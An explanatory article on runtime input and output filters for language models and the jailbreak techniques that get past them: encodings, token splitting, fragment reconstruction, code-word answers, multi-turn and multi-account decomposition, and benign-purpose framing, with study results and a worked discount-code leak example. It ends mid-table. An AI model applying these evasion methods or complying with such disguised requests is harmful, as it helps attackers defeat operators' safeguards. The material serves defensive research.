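# Runtime blocking rules and output filters against new ways of writing prompts that bypass them

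## What are runtime filters and blocking rules?

A runtime filter is a program outside a large language model that reads prompts or answers while the system is in use and can block them. Companies that offer language models to the public use these filters to enforce their policies, such as bans on help with weapons or breaking into computers. Engineers also call them guardrails, content filters or safety classifiers. Every filter applies one or more blocking rules, which are explicit conditions for stopping a text, such as a banned phrase or a score above a set number.

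People try to get around these filters with jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that make a system produce what its safeguards should have blocked. Many jailbreaks put a familiar forbidden request in a form that is new to the filter. The operator then makes a patch, a change to the filter that targets that particular bypass. How well a patch works depends on where in the system the rule sits and what it measures.

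### The path of a request

AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes the usual sequence as it works in Bedrock, the service through which Amazon's cloud customers run language models. The prompt first goes to an input filter, which reads nothing else. The service checks the prompt against all of the customer's policies in parallel to save time. If the prompt breaches a policy, the service discards the model's work and sends the user a message the customer wrote in advance. Otherwise, the model's answer goes to an output filter, which reads only the answer. If the answer breaches a policy, the service replaces it with another prepared message or masks the sensitive part. If not, the service passes the answer on unchanged. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, write this arrangement as Filter(LLM(Filter(*P*))), where *P* is the prompt.

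Chat products show an answer while the model is still writing it, which makes output filters harder to build. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an output filter from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, that gives a new score after every token (a word or piece of a word). The score estimates, from the text so far, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the answer stops once the score passes a set level. AWS lets its customers choose when to filter. According to its *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the service can hold back each chunk of text until the scan finishes, which adds some delay, or show chunks at once and cut the answer off later, in which case the user may already have read something forbidden.

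Small faults in the code around a filter matter. When Anthropic paid outsiders to attack a prototype, one reported attack at first appeared to have succeeded completely. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a programming error that let through up to 128 tokens after the output filter had correctly flagged the answer.

Input and output filters can also each catch attacks that the other misses. A user might ask the model to answer in a private code that a filter can't decode from the answer alone, so Anthropic trained its input filter to block attempts to set up such a code. An exchange classifier addresses the same problem by reading the answer together with its prompt. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists Llama Guard, a widely used open filter, as an example.

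Models that act as agents and call tools such as web search need more checkpoints. Microsoft offers four on its Foundry platform: the user's input, the agent's call to a tool, the tool's response and the final output. Over the last two years, product designers have also widened what counts as input. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* tells users that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

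### Refusals, blocks and jailbreaks

During training, developers teach a model to decline dangerous requests, and this behaviour is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A filter is software separate from the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's classifiers as smaller AI systems that work alongside the main one, and lists trained refusal and later analysis of misuse as further layers of defence. Users will find these layers hard to tell apart, so when a filter blocks a harmless question, it looks to the user as if the model refused.

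Published reports of jailbreaks often don't distinguish between getting past the model's trained refusal and getting past the filters. Many studies test attacks on a model with no filters, where a success shows only that the trained refusal failed. Xin and colleagues argue that an attack should count only if the prompt passes the input filter, the answer passes the output filter, and the answer is harmful. When they added filters to the test, at least one filter could detect nearly every technique they tried, and they conclude that earlier studies may have overestimated how well these attacks work in practice. It would also be a mistake to count a prompt as a jailbreak of the system if it passes every filter but the model refuses to answer. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of such guardrails, therefore report both the share of attempts that get past the guardrail and the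 share that also produce a harmful answer.

A jailbreak may unlock only one answer, but a universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most or all forbidden requests in a domain. Sharma and colleagues built their defence around universal jailbreaks. They argue that a novice who wanted to make a weapon would need reliable, detailed answers to a long series of questions and could not check those answers for mistakes, so a technique that worked only occasionally would be of little help. This argument is reasonable for chemistry and biology, where the work has many steps, but weaker where a single answer is enough to cause harm.

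Prompt injection is a different problem from jailbreaking, although filters often screen for both. In prompt injection, the model follows harmful instructions contained in material it reads, such as a web page or an email. The user, who is the attacker in a jailbreak, is usually the victim here. Microsoft separates attacks by the user from attacks hidden in documents, and scans both tool responses and user input for hidden attacks.

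### From word lists to trained classifiers

The simplest blocking rule matches text. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes lists of words or phrases that must match exactly, and regular expressions, which are patterns that match any string in a given format, such as an account number. These rules take almost no computing power to run, and anyone can look up why a rule was triggered. But Wang and colleagues note that a new technique need not contain the old pattern.

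A looser rule flags prompts that are similar to known attacks. In the method that *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes, the operator collects known attack prompts and uses an encoder model to turn each into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system converts each incoming prompt the same way and compares it with the stored lists, often by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. It flags the prompt if the similarity exceeds a chosen level. This catches paraphrases that a word list would miss, and the operator can add a newly discovered attack to the database without retraining anything. However, the system only compares prompts with past attacks, so what it catches depends on which attacks are in the database and which differences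 between prompts the encoder ignores.

Language models can also serve as filters. The operator writes a policy in ordinary prose, and the model reads it alongside the text in question and gives a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models made for this purpose, which produce their reasoning along with the decision. The operator can change the rule by editing the policy. However, these filters can use a lot of computing power. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning of this kind took as much as 16% of total compute in some launches of that period.

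A fine-tuned classifier learns its rule from examples. Developers gather thousands of texts labelled safe or unsafe and train a model on them to score new ones. The people who label the texts follow a written policy, which the classifier has to infer from their labels. Sharma and colleagues combine written rules with training on examples. They write a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, which allows content such as explanations of school chemistry and forbids content such as help with acquiring restricted chemicals. They use a language model to generate prompts and answers for each category, then translate, paraphrase and rewrite these using known jailbreak techniques, and train the classifiers on the result. Anthropic had begun with prompted classifiers, which are given instructions, and moved to fine-tuned ones partly because training let it repair weaknesses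 systematically and partly because specialised models can be cheaper to run.

OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can be more accurate than a more elaborate model that reasons directly from a policy. Operators combine the methods. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI runs a small, fast classifier over everything to find the relevant material, and the slower reasoning model reviews only that material.

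### What a filter can do

The simplest way to handle forbidden text is to refuse and show a fixed message instead of an answer. A filter can also redact part of the text, such as a phone number, or stop an answer midway. Some systems send the request to a weaker model, as Anthropic's Fable models do with many flagged questions about biology and cybersecurity. They may or may not tell the user about the switch. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, silently downgraded some requests about advanced AI development, a detail buried in a 319-page safety document. After researchers and other users complained, Anthropic moved to be more open about it.

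Filters can also record what they detect without blocking it. Microsoft lets model operators choose whether a filter only annotates a text or also blocks it. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a "detect mode" in which the filter runs on traffic without acting, so that customers can look for mistakes before they affect users.

### Thresholds and mistakes

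Most classifiers return a score, and the system acts when that score reaches a set threshold. Every threshold produces some false positives, which are harmless requests or answers that the filter blocks, and some false negatives, which are harmful ones that it lets through. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that get the forbidden result. The invented counts below show how these measures relate for a single input filter in front of a model that receives 100 harmful requests and 10,000 harmless ones.

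| Invented counts | Block at 0.9 or above | Block at 0.5 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 80 | 95 |
| Harmful requests let through (false negatives) | 20 | 5 |
| Harmful requests that the model then answers | 8 | 2 |
| Harmless requests let through | 9,980 | 9,800 |
| Harmless requests blocked (false positives) | 20 | 200 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 cuts the attack success rate from 8% to 2% but raises the false positive rate from 0.2% to 2%. At the lower threshold, 200 of the 295 blocked requests are harmless, about two in three. If there were ten times as much harmless traffic and the rates stayed the same, 2,000 of the 2,095 blocked requests would be harmless. When harmless requests far outnumber attacks, most of the requests a filter blocks can be harmless even if it lets nearly all harmless requests through.

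Some operators deliberately block requests that are probably harmless so that they miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the requests its classifiers block for this reason.

The threshold settings on commercial filters are easy to misread. By default, Microsoft blocks content of medium or high severity and allows low-severity content. Choosing "low" makes the filter stricter, because it then flags everything from low severity up, although Microsoft labels this setting "least restrictive" in its overview. Amazon's scale runs the other way, so a filter strength of "high" blocks text even when the classifier has little confidence that it is harmful.

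### Quick rules and slow repairs

Operators like runtime rules mainly because they can change them quickly. They can add a phrase to a blocklist, an attack to a database or a sentence to a written policy within hours, without changing the main model. Retraining a classifier takes longer but also leaves the main model unchanged. Rules also suit the many companies that build products on models they do not own and cannot retrain. AWS updates the models behind its filters to counter new attacks, with no action from customers, but still advises them to keep testing their own settings.

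Web security has used the same approach for years under the name "virtual patching". According to OWASP's *Virtual Patching Best Practices*, a guide from a non-profit web security foundation, makers of intrusion-prevention systems coined the term, which now mostly refers to web application firewalls. The firewall inspects traffic on its way to a website and blocks attempts to exploit a known flaw, while the faulty code stays unchanged until programmers fix it. Huang, D'Angelo and colleagues (2017), in *Talos*, examined 131 vulnerabilities in five open-source programs and found an average of 52 days between disclosure and the software patch. OWASP's *Virtual Patching Cheat Sheet* argues that halving the exposure in ten minutes is better than removing it in 48 hours.

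The drawbacks carry over as well. Quick workarounds tend to disable more than necessary. Huang and colleagues describe a web server with a flaw in one login method, where the only available setting switched off every method. This is the software equivalent of a false positive. OWASP recommends first running a new rule in a log-only trial, much like Amazon's detect mode. It also warns against rules that block only the exact attack in a tester's report, because they have little long-term value.

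The comparison fails in two ways, both of which make language models harder to protect. First, a web firewall can often define what is allowed. If a field on a page should contain only whole numbers, one rule can reject everything else. A prompt in ordinary language has no such format, so filters mostly have to define what is forbidden, and OWASP considers such rules faster to write but easier to evade. Second, the operator of a web application can remove a virtual patch once the underlying flaw is fixed. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks, so a filter rule may have to stay in place for as long as the model is in use.

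## Why does a familiar request in a new form get past a filter?

A model can often understand a request that is misspelt, encoded or scattered through the text. The filter in front of it compares the text with written rules or with patterns learned from earlier examples, and the new version may match none of them. Attackers look for wording that the model understands but the filter doesn't recognise. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) splits an attack into a payload, the instruction the attacker wants the model to follow, and a trigger, the technique for getting the model to follow it. A filter trained on thousands of examples of a payload may still miss it behind a new trigger.

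### A shop's discount code

Suppose a furniture shop runs a chatbot whose instructions contain a secret staff discount code, MAPLE25. An output filter blocks any reply containing "MAPLE25". A customer asks the chatbot to put hyphens between the characters, and the reply passes. The shop widens the rule to ignore capitals, spaces and punctuation, but the next customer asks for the number in words. The shop adds a step that turns number words into digits. Another customer then gets the chatbot to describe the code without spelling any of it.

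| Text in the chatbot's reply | Exact match | Ignoring capitals, spaces and punctuation | Also turning number words into digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPLE25 | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| M-A-P-L-E-2-5 | Misses | Blocks | Blocks |
| maple twenty-five | Misses | Misses | Blocks |
| the tree whose leaf is on Canada's flag, then a quarter of a hundred | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| The shelf comes in maple, 25 cm deep (harmless) | Lets through | Blocks | Blocks |

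In the bottom row, the wider rule blocks an honest answer to an ordinary customer because the sentence about the shelf contains "maple25" once its spaces and comma are removed. The rule still doesn't block the riddle.

Each of these rules defines a set of strings, but the shop wants to block every reply from which a customer could work out the code. Nobody can list those replies, because they depend on what the reader can infer, and a customer can agree on a new way of writing with the chatbot mid-conversation. Each new rule blocks some of them, but the customer needs only one unblocked reply that the chatbot can write. A trained classifier would do better than the shop's list, since it generalises from examples and catches variants that nobody wrote down. But its developers choose the examples, and a reply unlike any of them can get a low score even if it gives the code away.

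*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger version of the same contest, held at a machine-learning security conference. Each defence had to guard a secret string in the model's instructions. Teams could add further instructions, a filter in ordinary program code and a filter that used a language model. Like the shop, the three winning teams tried to block some altered forms of the secret. One team's filter removed the secret in changed case or with characters missing, another's covered letter-by-letter versions, and a third's covered several standard encodings. After the organisers rejected defences that made the model worse at answering unrelated questions, 44 remained, and attackers broke every one at least once.

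Only about 4% of the 137,063 attack chats succeeded, but one leak is enough to give the secret away, so a filter can stop most attempts and still fail at its job. Pfister and colleagues collected 279,000 attacks through a similar password game and counted an attack as successful if it revealed the password, whether or not the prompt looked malicious. They warn that tests based on detecting bad intent can overrate a defence that stops obvious attempts but misses subtle ones.

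### Form and meaning

Most filters that companies use are trained classifiers, and they have the same weakness. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call it the "decode gap" in *Blind, Not Weak*. They gave five widely used safety classifiers the same harmful requests in plain text and inside a wrapper of program code. The classifiers blocked 97.4% of the plain requests and 43.4% of the wrapped ones. One of the five, LlamaGuard-3, blocked 94% of both. But it also blocked 61% of harmless requests in the wrapper, compared with 10% without it, so it seems to have reacted partly to the wrapper itself.

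Translating a request back into plain language before filtering it can make the filter less effective. Zhang and colleagues had the protected model restate each request in a sentence or two. For requests wrapped in code, the classifiers blocked only 18–27% of the restated versions, fewer than without the restatement, because it had lost the details that showed the request was harmful.

When harmful requests appeared only as writing inside an image, classifiers that read only text blocked none of them. Once a program had transcribed the writing, they blocked 67–90%. They had missed the requests earlier because they had no text to classify. Transcription also raised the share of harmless requests that were blocked, by 9 percentage points with the classifier LlamaGuard-3 and by 69 with another, WildGuard. Those harmless requests came from a test set of questions that sound dangerous, so the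 increase would be smaller for ordinary users.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment used eleven disguises, and different ones got through for different requests, so covering one form at a time gives little protection. Against the best single classifier, the average disguise worked on 17–20% of the requests, but an attacker who could try all eleven succeeded on 66% of requests with one protected model and 82% with another.

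Money is part of the reason for the gap, because a filter has to run on all traffic and operators therefore want it small and fast. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's follow-up paper of January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues protected Claude Opus 4 with a filter they built from Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller and cheaper model. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) also point out in *Broken-Token* that a filter's developers may have trained it on different data from the model it protects, so an encoding that is common in the model's training data may be rare in the filter's.

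### Altered spelling and unusual tokens

A person can still read a request that contains misspellings, look-alike characters or punctuation inside words. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) groups these changes with rewording as ways to move a request away from the examples that developers used in safety training. It adds that filters also work less well in languages with little training data. An exact-match rule fails because the altered text no longer matches the text in the rule. A trained classifier fails because of how the text is split into tokens. Common words get a token of their own, but an unfamiliar spelling is broken into several short pieces, so the classifier receives a sequence unlike the ones it learned from. The main model receives the same kind of odd pieces, but it has usually been trained on enough text to recover the word.

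Any text can be split into tokens in a huge number of ways, but models normally see only one of them. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) kept the text the same and changed only how it was split. On one open model, OLMo-2-7B, splitting a token in two usually made little difference to how well the model predicted the words that followed. Yet an attacker who searches for the right splits can make a model answer requests that it would normally refuse. The researchers then trained simple classifiers to identify, from the model's internal state, the topic of the request and whether it was one to refuse. The attack made the refusal signal harder to read, but damaged the topic signal no more than random splits did. When the researchers added the refusal signal back, the model refused again.

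Wolf and colleagues connect this with "mismatched generalization", a term from a 2023 paper by Alexander Wei and two co-authors for cases where a model's abilities extend to unusual versions of a text but its safety training does not. Improving the model's understanding of these versions was not enough to close the gap. When the team trained OLMo-2-7B to treat harmless prompts alike even if they were cut up differently, its internal representations of harmful prompts moved most of the way back to normal, but the attack's success rate fell only from 40% to 31.5%. To make the model robust, they had to include harmful prompts in the training.

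The experiments concern the model's trained refusal and apply only partly to runtime filters. Someone who types into a hosted chatbot sends characters, and the company's software splits them into tokens. Unusual splits of correctly spelt text are therefore mainly a danger for models that people run themselves. But anyone can alter the spelling, which changes the tokens for both the filter and the model.

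An input filter can catch much of this without decoding anything. Zychlinski and Kainan measure the average number of characters per token. One English passage of 613 characters took 128 tokens, or about 4.8 characters per token. Shifting every letter three places along the alphabet raised the count to 294 tokens and lowered the average to 2.1. With a cut-off between 2.7 and 2.9, depending on the tokeniser, this average separated normal from encoded prompts with over 99% accuracy in a set of about 120,000 prompts and five encodings. They seem to have chosen the cut-off on the same prompts they tested it on, so results would probably be slightly worse on new material.

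The count works because it measures how unusual the text is, so a programmer who pastes in encoded data for a good reason would also trigger it. Chinese and Arabic text needed a second tokeniser so that it wouldn't be mistaken for encoded English. The count also can't catch a request that the attacker has reworded in ordinary English, since the tokens are normal. An output filter is a useful second check in all these cases, because an answer in plain language is as easy to recognise as ever, but the attacker can ask for the answer in an altered form too.

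### A request in pieces

In the January 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues describe two weaknesses that testers had found in Anthropic's earlier pair of filters, which screened prompts and answers separately. They call one the "reconstruction attack". The attacker breaks a forbidden request into fragments, scatters them through a longer harmless text (such as a large piece of code), and has the model put them together.

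When a prompt splits a forbidden request into pieces, no single passage contains the request. It appears only once the model joins the pieces, and an input filter that scores the prompt may not join them. The filter could still learn to recognise prompts that ask for this kind of assembly. But programmers, teachers and puzzle-setters also ask models to collect and join pieces of text, so a strict rule against it would block a lot of legitimate work.

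An output filter is better placed, because the model often writes out the assembled request, or at least an answer to it, in one piece. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who anticipated this and asked for disguised answers when they needed them. The disguises often resembled ciphers that Anthropic had already trained its input filter to block, but they appeared in the answer, which the input filter did not check. This was one reason Anthropic tried an exchange classifier, which checks both the prompt and the answer. Testers found fewer serious weaknesses per attempt in it.

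Much the same happens when a request is split into fragments in a picture. In one disguise that Zhang and colleagues tested, the request was scattered across the cells of a grid. The classifier blocked 29% of these requests when it received the protected model's one- or two-sentence summary of the picture, and 84% when it received the complete transcript. A summary leaves out fragments that look unimportant on their own, so a filter should get the raw text as well as any cleaned-up version.

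### An answer in substitute words

In *PARDEN, Can You Repeat That?*, Zhang, Zhang and Foerster (2024) make a good argument for putting the main filter on the output. An attacker designs the prompt but has less control over the answer, because the model writes it and tends to produce ordinary, well-formed text. They prompted the model to repeat its answer and treated a refusal as a sign of harm. For one Llama 2 model, this reduced the false positive rate to 2.0%, compared with 24.8% for the older method, when both caught 90% of harmful answers.

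The other weakness Anthropic describes, "output obfuscation", undermines this argument, because an attacker who does not write the answer can still tell the model how to write it. Testers got the model to replace the names of sensitive chemicals with innocent ones, or to answer in metaphors and riddles. An output filter then receives text that on its own appears to be about food flavourings, for example, and it is clear only from the prompt that the words stand for something else.

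Let *x* be the prompt and *y* the answer. An output filter can at best estimate P(harm | *y*), the probability that an exchange is harmful given only the answer, averaged over all the prompts that might have led to it. If the same answer appears in 999 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the correct score is 0.001, and more training cannot make a higher score accurate. An exchange classifier estimates P(harm | *x*, *y*), which can be close to 1 for the harmful conversation and close to 0 for the rest.

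Cunningham and colleagues note, however, that a filter can recognise many techniques, including standard encodings such as base64, from the answer alone. An input filter can still block an explicit request to use code words, but it has less evidence when the prompt is a riddle whose solution the attacker never states. An exchange classifier receives both the prompt and the answer, but it must still be capable of connecting them. In the shop's case, it would receive a request to describe the discount code, followed by a remark about Canada's flag. That riddle is not hard, but attackers can set harder ones.

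### A task spread over turns or accounts

These methods take little skill, and people with no technical training discover them on their own. Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, recorded about two million chat messages on the gaming platform, where many players are children and an automatic filter masks forbidden words before anyone sees them. They then studied 12,612 messages from 94 users whose messages the filter had already masked. These users changed spellings, adopted code words and tried different variants to see which got through. Most often, they spread a sentence over several consecutive messages, each too short to mean much. Because the researchers picked users with a record of violations, their figures don't measure how common evasion is among players in general.

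A filter that checks each input or output message separately will miss a meaning that builds up over several messages, but one that reads the whole conversation can catch it. Kaushik and colleagues recommend this for Roblox, but they expect that continuous checking would take too many resources with millions of users, so they suggest reserving it for users the filter has flagged repeatedly. In the 2024 contest, the attacker sent four or more messages in 15% of the successful chats and about 6% of the unsuccessful ones. Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that single-message tests are not enough to evaluate a defence.

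Reading the whole conversation does not help a filter if the parts of a request arrive in different conversations. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a test set of 253 harmful tasks, which a language model split into an average of six subtasks each. The tasks are split so that no subtask contains both the technical ability and the specific details that would make it harmful. To check that the subtasks looked innocent, the researchers showed each one to three safety classifiers without the original task or the other subtasks.

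An attacker can send such pieces from several accounts and combine the answers. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains why interpreting each request more accurately cannot solve this. Suppose three accounts ask for A, B and C, which are harmless separately but dangerous together. The accounts could belong to three strangers or to one person. The company's records are identical in both cases, so any filter that relies on them must treat both cases alike. It can either allow the requests, which helps the attacker if there is one, or block them and risk refusing three honest customers.

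Sun and colleagues built 91 tasks of this kind and gathered 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of work. They gave each defence the full history of requests and every link between accounts that the company could see. A defence could block at most 1% of the harmless requests for these pieces and 0.5% of other traffic. None of the ten defences stopped the attacks within those limits, not even one that had a perfect table showing which piece each request supplied. On kinds of task that were new to the defences, at least 99% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt.

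Defence is easier when honest users return through accounts the company recognises and the attacker has to use new ones, because a new account is then a useful warning sign, at least until the attacker can retry and learn from each block. Sun and colleagues also make the strong assumption that an attacker can open any number of accounts that the company cannot link. Identity checks or a fee for each new account, both among the remedies they propose, would make that assumption less realistic. These measures are separate from the text filter, and they somewhat reduce honest users' privacy and convenience.

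Filtering becomes even harder when agents can call tools and other agents. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes how an attacker can split a task among different tools and outside agents, and mix the parts with unrelated harmless requests, so that no tool or agent receives enough of the task to raise suspicion.

### A harmless purpose

Some requests are useful or dangerous depending on who makes them. A parent and a poisoner might both ask which household cleaners they must never mix. An engineer trying to fix a weakness in a program and a burglar trying to exploit it might both ask where it is. An attacker can describe such a task by its innocent purpose and doesn't need to disguise the request. Even if the filter interprets the request as well as the model does, the text doesn't show what the person intends to do with the answer.

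An input filter can't verify the purpose a user states, so it must either accept or ignore it. An output filter can more safely ignore the purpose when the answer would be too dangerous for anyone to have, because the purpose then makes no difference. In the 2024 contest, one winning team disguised its request as help with protecting the secret. That could get the model to comply, but a rule that searched the reply for the secret would have worked as well as before, provided the secret appeared in a form the rule covered.

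When an answer helps honest people far more often than attackers, neither kind of filter can tell the two groups apart by analyzing the text more closely. The operator also can't list every bad purpose for the filter to look for, and *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* treats the set of harmful intentions as unknowable in advance. The operator therefore has to decide how many honest users to turn away, which is the decision behind Anthropic's "safety margin". Evidence from outside the request, such as a record of earlier requests or proof of a user's profession, may justify a different decision for some people.

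### What a disguise costs the attacker

A model's answers tend to get worse when it also has to decode the question, reassemble it and write in code. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult but harmless multiple-choice science questions. The model answered 74.2% correctly without any disguise. Accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that each broke up the question and disguised the answer.

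The questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. One attack left the model only slightly better than chance, while the other preserved about half of the model's advantage over chance. An attacker who needs reliable instructions for something difficult would get little from the first attack and perhaps a fair amount from the second.

The researchers were more worried by this difference than reassured by the average loss. If every way past the filters ruined the answers, the loss would act as a second defence, and a company could tolerate some gaps in its filters. But two similar attacks differed by almost 17 points, which suggests that the loss depends on the particular disguise. If so, attackers can look for disguises that do less damage to the answers, and Cunningham and colleagues thought they would probably find them. Two attacks on one model are weak evidence for a general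 claim, but other experiments also support it.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave the loss its usual name and a definition:

jailbreak tax = (accuracy without safeguards − accuracy under the jailbreak) ÷ accuracy without safeguards

By the same formula, the two attacks on Claude Opus 4 reduced its accuracy by about 56% and 34%. The quality of instructions for a weapon is hard to grade, so Nikolić and colleagues made models refuse harmless questions in mathematics and biology, jailbroke them, and marked the answers. Some of the eight attacks they tried hardly reduced accuracy. Others lowered accuracy in mathematics by as much as 92%, although they got the models to answer about as often.

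Jailbreaks have since come to reduce accuracy less as models have improved. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers of Anthropic's safeguards, on five sets of science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, with the most time to think, lost 7.7%. Much of the difference came from decoding, since Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's filters, so the averages show how much accuracy a model loses when a request is disguised, not how often the disguise works. But Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% of its accuracy under the most effective attack on those filters, which an automated search had produced.

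Jailbreaks still lower models' performance on harder work. Averaged over all the models, they lowered performance by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which demands a lot of reasoning, and by 12.0% on a test that mostly demands recall. In a preliminary trial in which the model worked as an agent, the average loss was 40%. Zhu and colleagues still advise developers not to rely on this loss when arguing that a model is safe to release. It offers even less protection against requests split across several accounts or presented as harmless work, because these can be written in plain language that the model doesn't have to decode.

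Filtering also gets harder as the main model gets better at decoding. The production system in Anthropic's January 2026 paper includes a classifier built from Haiku 4.5, which could not read some of the ciphers that Opus 4.5 could. Such a classifier can learn to block text that looks like a cipher, but it will then have trouble telling a forbidden request from a harmless puzzle in the same cipher.

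## How well do filters stop attacks that are already known?

Filters should do well against published attacks because developers can train the filters on them. Xin and colleagues, mostly at the CISPA research centre in Germany, ran ten published attacks against complete systems, with filters that read both the prompt and the answer. They released their study in December 2025 and revised it in July 2026.

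### Ten attacks and six filters

The researchers took 417 non-overlapping harmful prompts from five public test sets. They matched each with a harmless prompt on the same topic, for example the history of bomb technology instead of how to make a bomb. The targets were five small open models and two of OpenAI's, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 judged whether the answers were harmful.

Some of the attacks search automatically for text that makes the model comply, while others, such as TAP, use a second language model to write and revise the prompt. Several disguise the request by rewording it, placing it in a story or, like DrAttack, splitting it up. CodeChameleon encrypts the request inside a programming task, and Crescendo leads up to it gradually over several turns.

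OpenAI's moderation service and LlamaGuard check for harmful content, while PromptGuard and InjecGuard are small classifiers that check for signs of an attack. GradSafe examines only the prompt and calculates how training the model to comply with it would change the model's weights. The sixth filter, o3, is a general OpenAI reasoning model that the researchers used as a judge.

The table gives results for four attacks on GPT-4o. The attack columns show how often the filter flagged neither the prompt nor the answer. The last column shows how many of the harmless prompts the filter flagged when they were sent without any attack.

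| Filter | TAP missed | DrAttack missed | CodeChameleon missed | Crescendo missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 35% | 50% | 41% | 23% | 5% |
| LlamaGuard | 28% | 17% | 13% | 4% | 6% |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 63% | 46% | 0% | 48% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 21% | 90% | 100% | 3% | 12% |
| o3 | 2% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 14% |

The shares of attack prompts that the filters missed overstate the danger, because they include attempts that the model itself refused. Crescendo got harmful answers to 43% of the requests when GPT-4o had no filter, but could have succeeded on at most 4% with LlamaGuard in place. A few figures elsewhere in the study contradict each other, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single number. For example, the study reports that PromptGuard flagged every prompt from one attack on the open model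 Mistral-7B, but also that it missed 57% of them.

Some of the attacks that worked best against an unprotected model were the easiest to filter. One attack, which adds an automatically found string to the request, succeeded on 99% of prompts with Mistral-7B, but five of the six filters caught every one of its prompts. Xin and colleagues point out that such prompts do little to hide what they ask for.

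### Why "at least one filter" is a weak guarantee

The study's main finding, that at least one filter can detect nearly every technique, depends heavily on PromptGuard and o3. PromptGuard detected every attack but also flagged every harmless prompt, so its results don't show that it can distinguish between them. The evidence for o3 is much better, but checking each sample took about seven seconds and cost about one cent. At that price, a service with ten million messages a day would spend about $96,000 a day on filtering.

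An operator also has to choose a filter before knowing which attack will come. GradSafe caught nearly all the Crescendo attempts but none of the CodeChameleon ones, while InjecGuard caught every CodeChameleon attempt but missed about half of the Crescendo ones. Running both filters would stop nearly all of both attacks but would still miss at least 36% of DrAttack's prompts.

To get the protection that "at least one" suggests, an operator would have to run all six filters and block whatever any of them flagged, which would block every harmless prompt in the test. The five filters other than PromptGuard would together block between 14% and 43% of the harmless prompts, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. Ordinary users would have fewer harmless prompts blocked, because the ones in the test were deliberately close to forbidden topics.

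Still, LlamaGuard did well on its own. It caught 96% of undisguised harmful prompts, flagged 6% of harmless ones, and took about 0.03 seconds. A single well-chosen filter can stop most published attacks with a false-alarm rate and delay that operators can accept.

### Anthropic's automated test

In early 2025, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested an input filter and an output filter that they had trained to block help with chemical weapons. They used a mixture of known and less familiar attacks, writing jailbreaks for ten forbidden questions by combining published techniques, techniques from the company's own testing, and changes to the text such as ciphers and translation. They kept only the prompts that worked on a model with no safety training.

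Sharma and colleagues report that 86% of 10,000 jailbreak prompts succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet without filters, and 4.4% succeeded with them. The filters raised the refusal rate for ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, which is within the margin of error for a sample of 5,000. They also increased the computation required by 23.7%.

The researchers also set aside 5,681 attempts that used techniques and text changes missing from the filters' training data, and the success rate of these attempts stayed below 5%. This is good evidence that a filter can learn to recognise disguises it wasn't trained on. Training on a wider range of disguises generally improved the results further.

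But only the form of these attacks was new, since all ten questions concerned the one subject the filters had learned to block. The researchers also chose the blocking thresholds that caught the most prompts in their jailbreak dataset, within limits on false positives, which may have improved the score slightly.

### Newly written prompts

Another weakness of public test sets is that a filter's developers may have trained it on the same or very similar prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten open filters on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. The best performer, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, fell from 91.0% accuracy on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

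These two figures are not directly comparable because about 500 of the public prompts are harmless, compared with only ten of the new ones, and a filter scores a point for each harmless prompt it lets through. The last two columns below use Young's totals to estimate how many harmful prompts each filter caught. The estimates are ranges because Young does not report how the filters handled the ten harmless new prompts.

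| Filter | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
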